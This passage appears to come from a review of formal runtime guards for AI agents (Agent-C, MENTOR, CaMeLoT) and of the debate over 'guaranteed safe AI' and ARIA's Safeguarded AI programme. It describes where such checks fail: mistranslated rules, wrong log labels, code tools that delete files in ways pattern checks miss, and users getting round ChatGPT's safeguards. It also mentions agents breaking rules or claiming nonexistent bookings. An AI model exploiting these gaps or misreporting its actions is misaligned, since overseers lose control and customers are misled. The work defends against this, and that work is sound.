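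Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on simulated customer service for a shop and an airline. The table compares Agent-C with AgentSpec, DynaGuard and no guard. DynaGuard is a language model that judges whether an agent's output follows the rules.

| Guard | Compliance, average over open-weight models | Shop tasks completed within the rules, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.8% | 25.5% |
| DynaGuard | 73.8% | 9.6% |
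| AgentSpec | 82.3% | 37.4% |
| Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% |

Compliance rose to 100% for two leading models of 2025, from 77.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 83.7% for GPT-5. Task success also rose, from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5.

Agent-C's perfect compliance follows from its design, since it lets through no call that breaks a rule. An agent that did nothing would also score 100%, so task success is the more informative result. It counts only tasks completed within the rules, so part of the improvement probably comes from tasks that the unguarded agent could already complete, but only by breaking a rule.

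### Adding duties

Blocking can leave an agent stuck. Anand and colleagues found that language-model agents often keep repeating a blocked call. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) adapts the strategy templates from Anand and colleagues' shields for trained policies so that the gate can also suggest what to do next.

One example is a company's rules for booking travel. An agent must check the distance before it books anything, and it must not book a flight for a trip under 500 km. For a given route, the first rule is ¬book W checked. The operator W works like U, except that the second event may never happen. An agent that checks the distance and then stops would satisfy both rules, so the specification also requires a successful booking before the run ends, written F booked.

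The method has an offline stage and an online stage. Offline, language models translate the manual into LTL formulas and constraints on the details of each call, such as the class of a ticket. A program then turns the formulas into a game between the agent and its environment and, as with the earlier templates, computes which calls are unsafe in each situation and which make progress towards an open duty.

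While the agent is running, the gate blocks unsafe calls, quotes the relevant part of the manual and suggests a permitted call. After safe calls, it reminds the agent of any open duties. If the designer has access to the model's token probabilities, the gate can also act while the model is writing a call. It removes tokens that lead only to unsafe tools, and it makes calls that make progress more likely each time the agent skips them, much as the earlier shields did with trips to the charger.

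The table shows how often two commercial models passed all five attempts at a task, averaged over each group of tasks. The gate sent its advice as text.

| Tasks | GPT-5.4 mini alone | With the gate | Haiku 4.5 alone | With the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 62% | 77% | 64% | 72% |
| Sneaky Sasquatch | 49% | 63% | 58% | 72% |
| Shop | 21% | 40% | 23% | 26% |
| Airline | 34% | 61% | 55% | 64% |

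The standard errors are between 5 and 8 percentage points, so the improvement for Haiku 4.5 on the shop tasks could be due to chance. The largest gain was on a separate set of healthcare tasks, where the small open model Llama 3.1 went from 0% to 85%.

Even with the gate, the agents failed many tasks. The gate prevents an agent from finishing while a duty is open, but only until the agent reaches a set number of calls. Errors in the translated rules can also cause failures. The translation stage ends when the formulas agree with a set of example runs or when it reaches a limit on attempts. Language models write both the formulas and the labelled examples, so both may contain the same misreading of the manual. Anand and colleagues say that agreement is evidence of a correct translation but doesn't prove it.

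Another way to avoid dead ends is to check a whole plan before the agent starts. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a system called CaMeLoT that turns an agent's plan into a finite model and checks it against temporal rules.

### From the log to the world

A proof about a rule checker shows that the calls it lets through satisfy a formula. Getting the result the designer intended depends on several further steps, each of which can fail even when the checker works perfectly.

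The formula may differ from the rule it is meant to express. In the shop Kamath and colleagues describe, a refund must go to the original payment method or to an existing gift card in the customer's account. Their formula accepts the original method or any method whose name contains "gift_card", so another part of the system must check that the card exists and belongs to the customer.

The log may also be inaccurate. Anand and colleagues use a language model to turn written tool results into labels such as "under 500 km", and a wrong label can make the gate allow a forbidden flight. Their gate checks only tool calls, so it can't stop the agent from telling a customer about a booking that doesn't exist.

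Tools that run code are harder to check because one call can do almost anything. To enforce a rule against deleting files, a checker can look for the usual commands, but a program can delete a file in many other ways, and no checker can work out in advance what every possible program will do. Wang and colleagues check the source code for known patterns, and they acknowledge that tracing how data moves through a program would be more accurate. A designer can avoid much of this problem by giving the agent narrow tools, such as one that can only read files, but the agent then can't do some tasks.

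Reported violation rates have similar weaknesses. Anand and colleagues left SOP-Bench out of their main results because the benchmark's scoring program ignores the details of tool calls and so accepts some runs that break the rules.

### The case for guarantees about the world

Dalrymple and colleagues want guarantees that cover effects as well as calls. Their proposal, "guaranteed safe AI", has three parts:

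- **A world model** describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world.
- **A safety specification** defines which effects are acceptable.
- **A verifier** proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or bounds the probability that it doesn't.

"Safety" here covers any important requirement on behaviour, so it is broader than Alpern and Schneider's class. The paper ranks world models from level 0, where there is no model, to level 5, where the specification holds in every possible world and no model is needed. A rule about the order of tool calls could arguably reach level 5, because the gate can enforce it whatever the tools do. But such a rule doesn't cover what happens after a call, and a rule against harming people requires a model.

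Dalrymple and colleagues mainly argue that testing can't provide enough confidence. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, and users found ways round its precautions within a day of its release. Tests also assume that future inputs will resemble the tested ones, which is doubtful when the system changes the world or when somebody is trying to make it fail. They compare AI to bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later cut the failure rate to under 0.4% per decade.

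A guarantee of this kind depends on the accuracy of its model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For 1,000 steps, this bound is 99% if ε is 1 in 100,000 and 37% if ε is 1 in 1,000.

### Objections and replies

Critics doubt that anyone can build the model or write the specification. In a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the software researcher Zac Hatfield-Dodds argued that a world model only shifts the problem to showing that the model matches reality. He would prefer developers to study the possible threats directly. One of his examples is an earlier proposal that DNA synthesis machines should prove their products safe for humans, which he thinks would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

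Ammann replied that a model can be useful without being exact if it includes everything that could really happen. She argues that showing that none of a virus's proteins can get it into a human cell is enough to guarantee that it can't infect people, so there is no need to simulate a whole body. She accepts that this test would also reject some useful gene therapies. Strict filters usually reject some useful things, and this may be acceptable for DNA synthesis. However, her argument depends on biologists knowing every way a virus could enter a cell.

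In a similar dispute over specifications, a commenter on Ammann's reply asked how anyone could formally specify that an AI system must not exploit human psychology. Ammann's answer is to define forbidden states for each use instead of harm in general. Steve Omohundro, who also co-wrote the 2024 paper, gives the example of a DNA machine that makes only sequences on a list approved by a biosafety board. The machine can check this rule, but the board still has to decide which sequences are harmful.

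Omohundro also answers the objection that large neural networks are too complex to verify. A gatekeeper can check each solution a network produces, along with a proof that the solution meets the specification, without analysing the network itself. This is a good answer if a formal specification exists. Ammann points out that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a formal model at least makes them explicit.

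The two sides disagree less about what is possible now than their language suggests. Ammann concedes that the approach is a poor fit for problems that depend on what individual people do, and for chatbots, because natural language is too open for a formal definition of safety. She recommends it for areas such as electrical grids and supply chains. Hatfield-Dodds objects that advocates cite such closed settings to show that guarantees are feasible, but cite the dangers of much more general AI to show that guarantees are needed. The shop's agent reads messages from strangers and writes back, so Ammann's concession implies that a designer can guarantee that it follows rules about refunds and bookings, but not that its advice is harmless.

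Hatfield-Dodds also called the proposal "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. The largest attempt at one is Safeguarded AI, a programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that it had dropped plans to train specialised AI for this work because general models were improving so quickly. He suggested a formally verified firewall as a first demonstration.

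Ammann, who was running the programme by May 2026, reports in *Safeguarded AI* (2026) that it had moved £18 million into tools for modelling and proof, and that early international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now focuses first on cybersecurity, where the system to model is mostly software. She cites an earlier US programme in which verified software, including some on a helicopter, withstood sustained attacks by testers. This is good evidence that verifying software works, but it doesn't answer the objection about modelling people or biology.

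Ammann expects that as AI finds more of the proofs, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people still have to check. The programme is therefore also funding tools that show reviewers hidden assumptions and counterexamples.
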